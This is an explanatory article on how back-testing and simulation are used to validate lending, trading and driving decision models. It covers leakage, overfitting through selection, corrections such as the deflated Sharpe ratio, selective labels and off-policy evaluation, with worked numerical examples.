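# Back-testing and simulation as checks on AI decision models, and what they miss in rare or new conditions

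## What are back-testing and simulation, and what do they assume?

Back-testing and simulation are two ways to test a model before anyone acts on its output. In a back-test, testers run the model on past data as if it had been in use at the time, then compare its outputs with what happened. In a simulation, an artificial environment, such as a computer-generated road or an invented population of borrowers, supplies the model's inputs and usually responds to its actions. Banks, investment firms and makers of self-driving cars rely heavily on these tests because they would otherwise discover a model's faults when real money and real people were at risk. How well the results predict performance in actual use depends on an assumption that the tests cannot confirm.

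### A lender's model

Suppose a personal-loan lender has ten years of records showing what each applicant earned and owed, which applications its staff approved, and which borrowers repaid. Its analysts use these records to build a model that estimates the probability that a new applicant will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed, within twelve months. The lender approves the loan if that probability is below 8% and refuses it otherwise.

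The probability by itself is a prediction. Once the lender adds the 8% cutoff, the model becomes a decision model, meaning that its output selects an action or directly guides one. Trading rules that place orders and software that brakes a car are also decision models. So are models that give advice, if somebody acts on it. For example, *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that gives a loan reviewer a default probability with supporting evidence and leaves the decision to the reviewer.

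To back-test the lender's model, the analysts run it on applications from an earlier year, using only the information that the lender held on the day of each decision. They note which loans the model would have approved and how those loans turned out. Tiwari dropped the field for a borrower's last payment from the data because that figure exists only after the loan has begun. Letting such later information into a back-test is called look-ahead leakage.

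A simulation of the same model needs a program that generates applicants and computes their finances month by month. It also needs scenarios, each of which specifies a situation and how it develops over time, such as unemployment rising from 4% to 9% over eighteen months while interest rates stay high. Simulated borrowers lose jobs and miss payments, and each loan the model approves adds to the borrower's debts the next month.

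### Test data and later data

Analysts would overstate the model's performance if they tested it on the same loans it learned from. Simonian (2024), in *Investment Model Validation*, a guide for investment professionals, calls such in-sample tests a form of "cheating". Developers usually avoid this by splitting the records into three sets. The model learns its patterns from a training set. Developers use a validation set to adjust settings that training does not fix, such as how complex the model may become, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Data are out-of-sample when nobody has used them to build, tune or select the model, so a validation set stops being out-of-sample once developers use it to make choices about the model.

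Out-of-time data are out-of-sample data from a later period than the training data. Suppose the lender sets aside a random fifth of its ten years of applications. That test set is out-of-sample but not out-of-time, because the model has trained on other loans from the same months and the same economy. Setting aside the last two years instead gives a harder and more realistic test, because in use the model will only score applications made after those in its training data.

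Whether records are split at random or by date can make a large difference to test results. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared the two methods using second-by-second fuel readings from a ship, the CCGS *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*. Researchers trained six models on a random 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this over ten random draws. They then trained the models on the earliest 80% and tested them on the last 20%. Under the random split, every model's test score stayed close to its training score. Under the split by date, the two scores differed widely for the tree-based ensembles (models that combine many decision trees), and the ranking of the two families of models reversed. A random split puts readings taken a second apart into both the training and test sets, so the test measures little more than a model's ability to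 fill in gaps. Loan applications are less alike than readings a second apart, so the effect may well be milder for them.

Tiwari split 1,345,310 loans from Lending Club, an American online lending platform, by date. The training set held 1,119,699 loans from 2007 to 2016, the validation set 169,300 from 2017 and the test set 56,311 from 2018. The default rate was 19.70% in the training set, 23.12% in the validation set and 15.75% in the test set, whereas a random split would have given all three sets similar rates. Some of the drop in 2018 may be an artefact, because Tiwari kept only loans that had been fully repaid or written off, and many of the loans issued in 2018 were probably still running when the data ended.

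*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses records from the Danish lender Nykredit to predict whether an existing borrower will default within a year. The researchers developed it on 129,789 borrowers from August 2017 to December 2019 and tested it again on 177,338 from January 2021 to December 2024. The one-year gap keeps outcomes in the development data from running into the test period, because a borrower observed at the end of 2019 could default at any time in 2020. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the European Central Bank wants banks to validate machine-learning models on both out-of-sample and out-of-time data.

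### Open and closed loops

If the lender's model refuses an applicant in a back-test, the historical record does not change. The back-test is therefore open-loop, meaning that the model's actions do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the inputs it receives next. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for cars. When driving software is tested on a fixed sequence of recorded camera images, its command to brake does not change the images that follow. In a closed-loop simulation, the car slows down and the next image is different.

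How much this matters depends on the decision. One personal loan barely affects the economy, but a large order on a stock exchange moves the price against the buyer. Simonian counts this market impact among the costs that researchers can study in a back-test, but they have to estimate it because the historical price comes from a market in which nobody placed the order. A lender's decisions also add up. If it turns down a whole class of applicants, they may borrow elsewhere or stop applying, and next year's applications will no longer look like last year's.

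A simulation can be open-loop or closed-loop. An analyst who generates ten thousand artificial applications and only records which ones the model approves has run an open-loop simulation.

### Rare and novel conditions

A rare condition is a known kind of situation that occurs too seldom to be well represented in a test. The lender's records may contain eleven applicants who had just arrived from abroad and had no credit history in the country. The lender then knows that such people apply but has far too few cases to judge how well the model handles them.

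A novel condition is one that appears in neither the past record nor the chosen scenarios. Suppose the government orders a six-month halt to loan repayments, and nothing like it appears in the lender's ten-year record. The back-test does not cover it, and the simulation does so only if someone thought to include it in a scenario. Once someone includes it, the condition is no longer novel in this sense, even if the scenario describes it badly.

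Much change is more gradual than that, and can be described in terms of regimes, which are periods or settings in which the relations between causes, inputs and outcomes stay roughly stable. Ten years of loans may cover several regimes or only one. A longer record usually contains more rare events, but it is also more likely to include regimes that have ended. Simonian warns that it can bring in data with little bearing on the present, and asks whether the economy of the 1930s, when some people still travelled by horse and buggy, is relevant to today's markets. Statistical regime-switching models can help sort the past into periods of, say, low and high growth, though Simonian says most of them have forecast poorly.

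### Results and reasons

Outcome quality is how good the results of the decisions are. Testers measure it by error, loss, harm or profit, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Tiwari's model classified 65.44% of the 2018 loans correctly. Since only 15.75% of the loans defaulted, a rule that predicted repayment for every applicant would have scored 84.25% without catching a single defaulter. Tiwari also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The model scored 0.7109, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. For a lender, the interest earned on good loans minus the money lost on bad ones would be more informative than either figure.

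The rationale of a decision is the features and reasoning that produced it, whether or not the decision turned out well. Two versions of the lender's model might approve the same past applications, and so have identical back-tests, even though one relies on income and debts and the other on the applicant's postcode. Simonian gives a related case from trading, in which a model earns superior returns over several decades, but most of the gain turns out to come from a small number of trades. The profit in the back-test is real, but it may be due to luck.

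### The assumption behind each method

Anyone who relies on a back-test assumes that the future resembles the record. Write ℓ(d, y) for the loss when the model decides d and the outcome is y. Over n past cases, the back-test gives an average loss of

(1/n) × [ℓ(d₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(dₙ, yₙ)].

This average is a fair estimate of future losses only if future cases come from the same distribution as the past ones. For the lender, the distribution can change because the mix of applicants changes, such as when an advertising campaign brings in younger people. It can also change when the mix stays the same but the link between application and outcome shifts, such as when a steep rise in rents makes people with the same income and debts default more often.

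In lending, the assumption tends to become less accurate over time. *PDx* (2025) found that models lost predictive power on loan data when they were not updated. The paper proposes a system for regular updating, so the finding supports its own case, but the decline occurred in every type of model it tested: logistic regression, neural networks and two tree-based methods.

Anyone who relies on a simulation assumes that reality resembles the simulator and its scenarios. The historical record matters less here, since a tester can simulate a recession or a child running into the road whenever they want. But the simulator must accurately reproduce details such as how borrowers behave or how tyres grip a wet road, and the tester must choose suitable scenarios. The tests will miss problems if either the simulator is inaccurate or the set of scenarios is poor. The difference between what happens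 in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation is called the reality gap.

*Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) includes the use of assumptions that do not hold in a particular context in its definition of model risk. On that definition, a model with no calculation errors can still be wrong for the time and place in which it is used.

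Some tests combine the two methods and so rely on the assumptions of both. For example, engineers rebuild traffic scenarios from logs of real drives, and investment researchers make synthetic price histories by resampling real ones. The comparison below covers each method on its own.

| | Back-test | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Past records | Scenarios that testers write, generate or rebuild from records |
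| Do the model's actions have effects? | No, the record stays as it is | Usually, within the simulator |
| What testers measure | Error, loss or profit, set against what happened | Error, loss, harm or profit in the simulated course of events |
| What testers take on trust | The future resembles the record | Reality resembles the simulator and its scenarios |

### Where the methods come from

Oceanographers and meteorologists call a back-test a hindcast. They enter the known or closely estimated conditions of a past event into a model and compare the result with what observers recorded. Ocean waves suit the method well because wind generates them, so a good wave model should reproduce a past storm's waves from its winds.

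Traders started using back-tests to choose their rules for buying and selling. In 1992 Robert Pardo's book on trading systems described walk-forward analysis, in which a trader tunes a rule on one stretch of prices, tests it on the next, and then moves both stretches forward. On 4 January 1996 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issued its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, which brought back-tests into the rules for banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. The Committee has since superseded this framework.

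Each day such a bank's model produced a value-at-risk, a loss that the day's trading should exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors counted the exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger, over about 250 trading days. Strictly speaking, this was a check on forecasts that the bank had already made and not a rerun of the past, but the comparison of output with outcome is the same. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

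C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The expected number is 2.5. Up to four exceptions put a bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone, where something is almost certainly wrong with the model.

The Basel Committee used zones because no single threshold works. Supervisors who rejected a model at its first exception would reject 91.9% of accurate models. If they waited for seven exceptions, they would still accept 37.5% of models that cover only 97% of days. The difference between 97% and 99% coverage is large, because with normally distributed results the accurate 99% risk figure is nearly 25% larger. The Committee acknowledged that such tests have limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but still preferred them to a standard based purely on judgment.

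Engineers use simulators where real tests are too dangerous or too slow. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. The set-ups they describe differ in how much is real. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and its surroundings are computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical part, such as the car's control computer, and in vehicle-in-the-loop testing a real car responds to virtual traffic.

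Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now replay old conversations for a similar purpose. Before releasing a new version, they give it a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and examine its answer. But the user's next message was a reply to the old version, so the rest of the record may not fit the new answer.

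## How is a back-test run, and why do good results often fade?

Most rules for running a back-test keep out information that nobody had on the day of the decision. The others stop analysts from trying so many versions of a model that one looks good by luck. Analysts can easily break either kind of rule without noticing, and the model then scores better in the back-test than it does in use.

### The procedure

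The lender's analysts begin by reconstructing each past application as it stood on the day it was made. This is hard because business databases overwrite old values. If staff updated a borrower's income when she asked to postpone a payment, the database now holds a figure from a time when she was already in difficulty, and using it gives the model information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Statistical agencies also revise unemployment rates months later, so a back-test should use the figures as first published.

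Next, the analysts divide the record by date and leave a one-year gap between the training loans and the test loans, as in the Nykredit study. A model for use from the start of year six can learn only from loans made by the end of year four, because the outcomes of later loans are not all known by then. With ten years of records, the schedule might look like this:

| Run | Train on loans from | Gap | Test on loans from |
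|---|---|---|---|
| First | Years 1–4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Second | Years 1–5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| Third | Years 1–6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
| Final, once only | Years 1–7 | Year 8 | Year 9 |

Refitting the model each year and testing it on later loans is called rolling re-estimation, or walk-forward analysis among traders. It copies what the lender would do in practice and gives several test years, so the result doesn't rest on a single year that may have been unusually good. Year ten is missing because some of its loans have had less than twelve months in which to default. The test also lacks outcomes for applicants whom the staff rejected, and changing the refitting schedule can't supply them.

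The score should include what the decisions would have cost. The lender pays interest on the money it lends and spends more on chasing late payments. Traders pay fees and often get a worse price than the one on the screen. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 AI trading methods on ten cryptocurrencies and deducted the exchange's fees from the back-tested returns, including 0.10% for each purchase or sale of coins. At that rate, a rule that bought and sold its whole holding once a day would lose 0.2% a day to fees, or just over half its capital in a year.

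Back-testing software can also introduce errors. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), the same strategy can get materially different results from different programs, even if it passes every statistical check for luck.

The last row of the table is the final test. The analysts can return to years six to eight as often as they like to compare versions of the model, but they should run the chosen version on year nine only once. If they adjust the model after seeing the result, year nine is no longer out-of-sample. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a now-closed trading website. Wiecki advised those users to set aside the most recent six months, test on them once at the end, and discard any idea that did badly.

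Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, praise a stricter version of this. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that six months later they would publish its results on prices from after the conference.

### How leakage, missing failures and random splits inflate the score

Look-ahead leakage can be crude. The winner of Quantopian's first contest told Wiecki and colleagues, in a reply to them, that he had picked his stocks by searching the web for lists such as the best performers of 2013. The required back-test ran over a period those lists covered, so his result was excellent. His algorithm also did well during the month of the contest, but it failed when the market turned down.

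Other leaks are harder to see. If the lender's analysts fill in missing incomes with the average over all ten years, wages from year ten affect decisions in year two. A language model's training text may describe the test period. The most common leak is the in-sample test, which tests a model on the same data used to fit it. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculate how much this inflates the model's measured performance.

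A version with a single trading signal shows the mechanism. Suppose the next day's return is r = βs + ε, where s is the signal (last month's price change, say), β is its true strength and ε is noise. A regression over past days estimates β as

b = β + Σsε / Σs².

The trader holds a position of b × s and so earns b × s × r each day. Over the days used for the estimate, the error in b adds some terms that average zero and one that does not:

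(Σsε)² / Σs².

This is a square divided by a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. On new days the noise is different, and the corresponding term averages zero. Each extra signal adds another false gain of this kind. In a simulated case study of commodity futures with a many-parameter model, Jacquier and colleagues found that a strategy with a ten-year back-test could be expected to keep only about 30% of its measured performance on new data. They note that rolling re-estimation removes the look-ahead, but that the model can still overfit, learning the noise in each training period along with the pattern.

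Survivorship bias arises when failed cases are missing from the record. Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans in year three and 100 defaulted. It sold 60 of the bad debts to a collection agency and deleted the accounts. The record now shows 40 defaults among 940 loans, a default rate of 4.3% instead of 10%. The model looks safe because those 60 defaults are in neither the training set nor the test set. Investors make the same mistake when they back-test a rule on the companies in today's share index, since companies that went bankrupt have dropped out of it.

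Splitting loan records at random also leaks information about the test set into training, though probably less than it does with the ship's fuel readings. If a large employer closes one summer, a random split puts some of the affected borrowers in the training set and others in the test set. The model then scores well on defaults whose cause it learned about in training.

### The best of many tries

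Analysts who avoid all these errors can still mislead themselves through selection. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes a financial adviser who sends out 10,240 letters, half predicting that a share will rise and half that it will fall. A month later he writes again only to the 5,120 people who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and know nothing about the other letters. An analyst who tries many versions of a model and reports the best one does much the same thing, often without intending to deceive anyone.

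The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of a strategy's return for the risk it takes. It is the average return above that of a safe investment, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If μ is the average excess return per period, σ its standard deviation and q the number of periods in a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is

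SR = (μ / σ) × √q.

A worthless trading rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. Over y years of data, the measured ratio roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√y. For five years that standard deviation is 0.45. If an analyst tries N independent worthless rules and keeps the best, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues show that its expected annual Sharpe ratio is approximately

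(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.5772 and e is about 2.718. With 45 rules, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket comes to

0.4228 × 2.01 + 0.5772 × 2.40 ≈ 2.24.

Dividing by √5, which is also about 2.24, gives an expected Sharpe ratio of 1 for a rule with no merit at all.

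The paper overstates the danger when it warns that anyone who tries more than 45 rules on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. On its own assumptions, a single worthless rule has a 1.3% chance of reaching 1, and the chance that at least one of 45 reaches it is about 44%. The expected ratio of the best rule is still 1 because that rule sometimes scores far higher. Even so, anyone with a computer can easily try more than 45 rules. With 1,000 rules, the expected best ratio rises to 1.46, and the analyst would need ten and a half years of data to bring it back to 1.

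The same arithmetic works for any noisy score, with its standard error in place of 1/√y. Suppose the lender compares 45 equally good versions of its model, and chance alone makes their measured profits per loan vary with a standard deviation of €10. The top-scoring version will look about €22 per loan better than it is.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but most real ones overlap. Bailey, Ger and colleagues built an online tool that generates random prices and searches for the most profitable combination of which day of the month to trade, how long to hold and when to cut losses. In 400 runs, the winning rules had Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 for the prices used in the search and on zero for fresh prices. Half of the runs tried 55,000 combinations over ten years of prices, for which the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.35. The actual figure is probably lower because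 a rule that sells after twelve days makes nearly the same trades as one that sells after thirteen.

Holding data back does not solve the problem if the analysts keep testing models on it. Someone who tries enough versions of a model will find one that does well on both the training data and the held-back data by chance.

One informal check is to test settings close to the best ones. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, compared unpredictable prices with artificial prices that a rule could exploit. Good and bad settings were mixed together with no pattern on the unpredictable prices, while the good settings formed a smooth region on the artificial ones. A rule that works with a 12-day holding period but loses money with 11 or 13 is therefore suspect.

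### Correcting for selection

Analysts can correct for selection by asking more of a result when it is the best of many. The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, does this by comparing a strategy with the best result that luck would be expected to produce:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of returns, and SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, not annualized. SR₀ is the expected best Sharpe ratio from N worthless tries, calculated as above. γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which are 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. They are included because the plain Sharpe ratio understates the risk of strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally suffer a huge loss.

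Suppose a rule has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If the analyst tried only that rule, SR₀ is zero and the deflated ratio is about 0.99, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. If the same rule, with the same trades and profits, was the best of 45, SR₀ is about 1 a year and the deflated ratio drops to 0.50. The deflated ratio is not the probability that the rule has merit, because that also depends on how common good rules are among those the analyst tries.

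*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies the correction to trading strategies chosen after 545 trials and tested over 139 days. The threshold, SR₀, came to 0.26 a day, or roughly 4 a year, and none of the strategies came close to it. With so few days of data, a rule with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would almost certainly fail too, though many investors would want it. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on scoring back-tests and should also ask whether the rules for accepting a strategy work and what is lost by using them.

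The correction also depends on an honest count of trials, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report one. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses language models to search for trading strategies, and its software records every distinct strategy the search evaluates, so the count does not depend on anyone's memory.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, take another approach and test whether picking the winner of a back-test is a good way to choose at all. One implementation, fynance's *pbo*, a function in a software library, works as follows:

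1. Run every version of the strategy over the same periods and record its return in each one.
2. Cut the record into 16 consecutive blocks.
3. Use eight blocks to choose a winner and the other eight to test it. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
4. Each time, find the version with the best score in the first half and rank it among all N versions in the second half, counting from the worst. Divide that rank by N + 1 to get r, a number between 0 and 1.
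5. Calculate λ = ln(r / (1 − r)), which is zero or less when the winner does no better than the middle of the field.

The probability of back-test overfitting is the share of the 12,870 splits in which λ is zero or less. If every version is equally worthless, the version that ranks first in one half is equally likely to take any rank in the other, and the probability is about 0.5. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, teaches students to reject a strategy when this probability is above 0.05.

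Sun and Lyuu point out that the method applies only when choosing among several strategies. It measures how stable the ranking is, so a low probability of overfitting does not mean the winner makes money. If every version loses money and one reliably loses the least, the probability will be close to zero. It will also be low if one version benefits from the same leak in every block.

### What happened after the back-test

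Several groups have compared back-tests with later results, though not all of those results came from invested money. Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 Quantopian algorithms with at least six months of out-of-sample results, meaning results on market data not used in the back-test. The Sharpe ratio and other common back-test measures predicted very little about later performance. Their R² was below 0.025, which means each accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in those results. The gap between back-test and later performance was larger for algorithms that had been back-tested more often, as the theory of selection predicts. The study does not present the out-of-sample results as profits from real accounts.

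A back-test's volatility and its largest fall from a peak did, however, help to predict later results. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each back-test reached an R² of 0.17.

Investment banks sell strategies with fixed rules and a published back-test. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) summarises a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 such strategies from 15 banks. The study compared each strategy's back-test with its "live" period, which began when the bank launched the strategy and could no longer change its rules. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the back-tests, which averaged 10.7 years, and 0.31 in the live periods, which averaged 4.6 years. The median fall in the ratio was 73%, and the fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. The returns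 are those of an index before fees, so investors would have earned less.

Liu (2026) found much the same in a newer and larger study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, which examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. Liu scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year and compared the last twelve months before launch with the first twelve months after it. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. The true gap is probably wider, because the data leave out trading costs and strategies that the institutions tested but never launched. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

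Selection among many versions explains only part of this fall. Liu found that strategies launched after an unusually good period for their type declined the most, and that back-tests had almost no predictive value when strategies were measured against others of the same type. Much of the apparent skill before launch came from market conditions that had favoured the whole group.

Yu and colleagues trained 24 machine-learning methods on data from 2021 to 2023, chose settings on 2024 data and back-tested on 2025 data. In the back-test, 23 of the 24 made a profit. The researchers then ran eight of the best with simulated money on a real exchange from June to September 2026, and only two made a profit. The median return of the eight fell from 36.0% in 2025 to −9.8% in those months, when simply holding Bitcoin returned 30%.

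Most of the collapse came from the new period rather than from delays and poor prices. When the researchers ran ordinary back-tests over the same months of 2026, the eight methods had a median return of about −17%, worse than in simulated trading. Some of the collapse was to be expected, because the researchers had picked these methods for their good results in 2025.

The live stage ran four methods for four weeks. One made a profit, and the median return was −0.56% while Bitcoin gained 11.63%. The gap between the intended price and the actual price was nearly six times as large as in simulated trading, so execution mattered with real money. However, four weeks is too short to judge the methods, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over that period is about 3.6, which is larger than the difference between an excellent strategy's ratio and a worthless one's.

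### What a clean back-test establishes

Jess Stauth, one of Wiecki's co-authors, disagreed with Quantopian users who concluded that their back-tests were worthless. She replied that a back-test can rule out ideas that would plainly have lost money and expose faults in an algorithm that a short trial would miss. A poor result is often easier to interpret than a good one, because leakage, survivorship and selection nearly always push the score up. If a model fails even with those advantages, its makers have little reason to expect it to do better in use.

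A back-test on data that played no part in choosing the model estimates the model's average performance, with a margin of error. For a trading rule, the margin is wide. If an analyst tries only one rule on five years of data and measures an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9.

The lender can do better because it has many more separate outcomes. Suppose the model approves 5,000 of the test loans from year nine and 250 of them default, a rate of 5%. The standard error is

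√(0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 4.4% to 5.6%. This calculation treats each default as independent, but borrowers in a weak economy tend to default together. The earlier test years give a more realistic margin. If the default rates in years six, seven and eight were 4.1%, 6.8% and 4.6%, the lender should expect a rate near 5% in a typical year and allow for a point or two either way. That forecast is for applicants and economic conditions like those of years six to nine. It is also an average over all the loans, so it says very little about a group as small as the eleven newly arrived applicants with no credit history.

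## Can past records judge decisions that were never taken?

The 5% default rate for year nine came from 5,000 loans that the lender's staff had approved and its model would have approved too. Applicants whom the staff refused have no repayment record. Suppose the model would have approved 1,000 of them. Its default rate could then be anywhere from 4.2% (250 in 6,000), if all 1,000 had repaid, to 20.8% (1,250 in 6,000), if all had defaulted, and the back-test cannot narrow that range.

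### Missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could look up whether someone defaulted if the loan officers had approved them and the AI system would have refused them, but there was no outcome to check when the officers had refused someone the system would have approved. A back-test can therefore show that a new model avoids bad loans, but not that it finds good borrowers whom the staff missed, and finding such borrowers may be the lender's main reason for wanting the model.

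Doctors have the same problem, because they order the definitive test for a disease mostly for patients they already suspect of having it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, traces the medical literature on this "verification bias" back to 1983.

Few lenders know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one that tried to find out, Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 applicants Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. It also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned away, and 66% of them fell that far behind.

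Analysts often predict how refused applicants would have behaved by looking at approved applicants with similar incomes and debts. This works only if the staff based their decisions on recorded information alone. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that is missing from the model's data. Approved applicants with the same recorded income and debts mostly have no such judgment, so a prediction based on them understates the refused applicant's risk.

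*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests relying on human judgment for cases that experts consistently decide the same way. This is sensible where the experts are right, but analysts who count every unanimous refusal as correct will never discover a group of good borrowers whom all the loan officers wrongly refuse.

### Weighting old decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule, or policy, would perform from data gathered under an old one. It works best if the old rule was partly random, so that similar people sometimes received different decisions. The analyst gives more weight to cases in which the old decision matches the one the new rule would make.

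For case i, let xᵢ be what the lender knew, aᵢ the action it took and rᵢ the result, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the old rule takes action a given x, and π(a | x) the same probability under the new rule. The importance-weighting estimate of the new rule's default rate is

V = (1/n) × [w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ], where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ).

If the new rule would take an action twice as often as the old one did, each recorded case of that action counts double. These weights make the estimate correct on average because an action appears in the record with the old rule's probability, μ, and multiplying by π/μ gives the new rule's probability, π.

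The method requires overlap, which means that μ(a | x) must be above zero wherever π(a | x) is. If a lender refused everyone with a predicted default risk of 8% or more, its probability of approving them was zero, so the record has no approvals in that group to weight. The information in x must also include everything that influenced both the old decision and the outcome. Otherwise, the weighted estimate repeats the error with the court judgment.

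Suppose the lender gave most of 10,000 approved borrowers its usual three-year loan (action A) and gave a random 2% of them a five-year loan (action B). It now wants to know how many would default within twelve months if everyone received a five-year loan. The new rule always chooses B, so every three-year loan has a weight of zero and each of the roughly 200 five-year loans has a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50. If 10 of the 200 borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate is

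10 × 50 / 10,000 = 5%.

The estimate depends on only 200 cases, so its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 3.0 percentage points.

The lender gave five-year loans to 200 of its 10,000 borrowers, or 2%. Two more defaults among those 200 would raise the estimated default rate to 6%. If all 10,000 borrowers had received five-year loans, the margin of error would have been 0.4 percentage points. To get the margin down to one point, the lender would need about 1,800 five-year loans. If it kept giving them to 2% of borrowers, it would have to lend to about 91,000 people.

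### Doubly robust estimation

Analysts can also train an outcome model to predict what would happen under each action, and then average its predictions for the actions the new rule would take. This uses all 10,000 borrowers, but any error in the outcome model goes straight into the answer. Doubly robust estimation starts from those predictions and uses the weighted cases to correct them:

V = average over all cases of [ m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

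Here m(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted result of the action the lender took, and m(xᵢ, π) is the predicted result under the new rule. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 4% default rate on five-year loans, both for all 10,000 borrowers and for the 200 who received such loans. That is 8 predicted defaults among the 200, but 10 occurred. The correction is 50 × (10 − 8) / 10,000, or one percentage point, which raises the estimate to 5%.

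*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applies this idea to decision rules and explains that it is called "doubly robust" because the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities behind the weights or the outcome model's predictions are accurate. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the new rule must also be fitted on data not used to evaluate it, for much the same reason that a back-test must be out-of-sample.

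A good outcome model also reduces the noise, but only slightly for loans, because individual defaults are hard to predict. If the model explained a tenth of the variation in who defaults, the margin of 3.0 points would fall only to about 2.9. The noise depends much more on how closely the new rule resembles the old one, as *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) also found. Where the old rule never took the action, there are no recorded outcomes to correct the model's prediction, so the estimate is that prediction alone.

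### Treatments that take many decisions

When a rule makes several decisions about the same patient, the analyst multiplies the weights for those decisions together. If the new rule always picks a single action in each situation, one disagreement with the doctor makes the product zero. A rule that agrees with doctors 70% of the time, independently at each of 13 decisions, would match a patient's entire treatment only about 1% of the time (0.7¹³).

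Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how few past records can match the choices of a new decision rule. They used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a rule learned from the records chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The test set held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment the rule recommended. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

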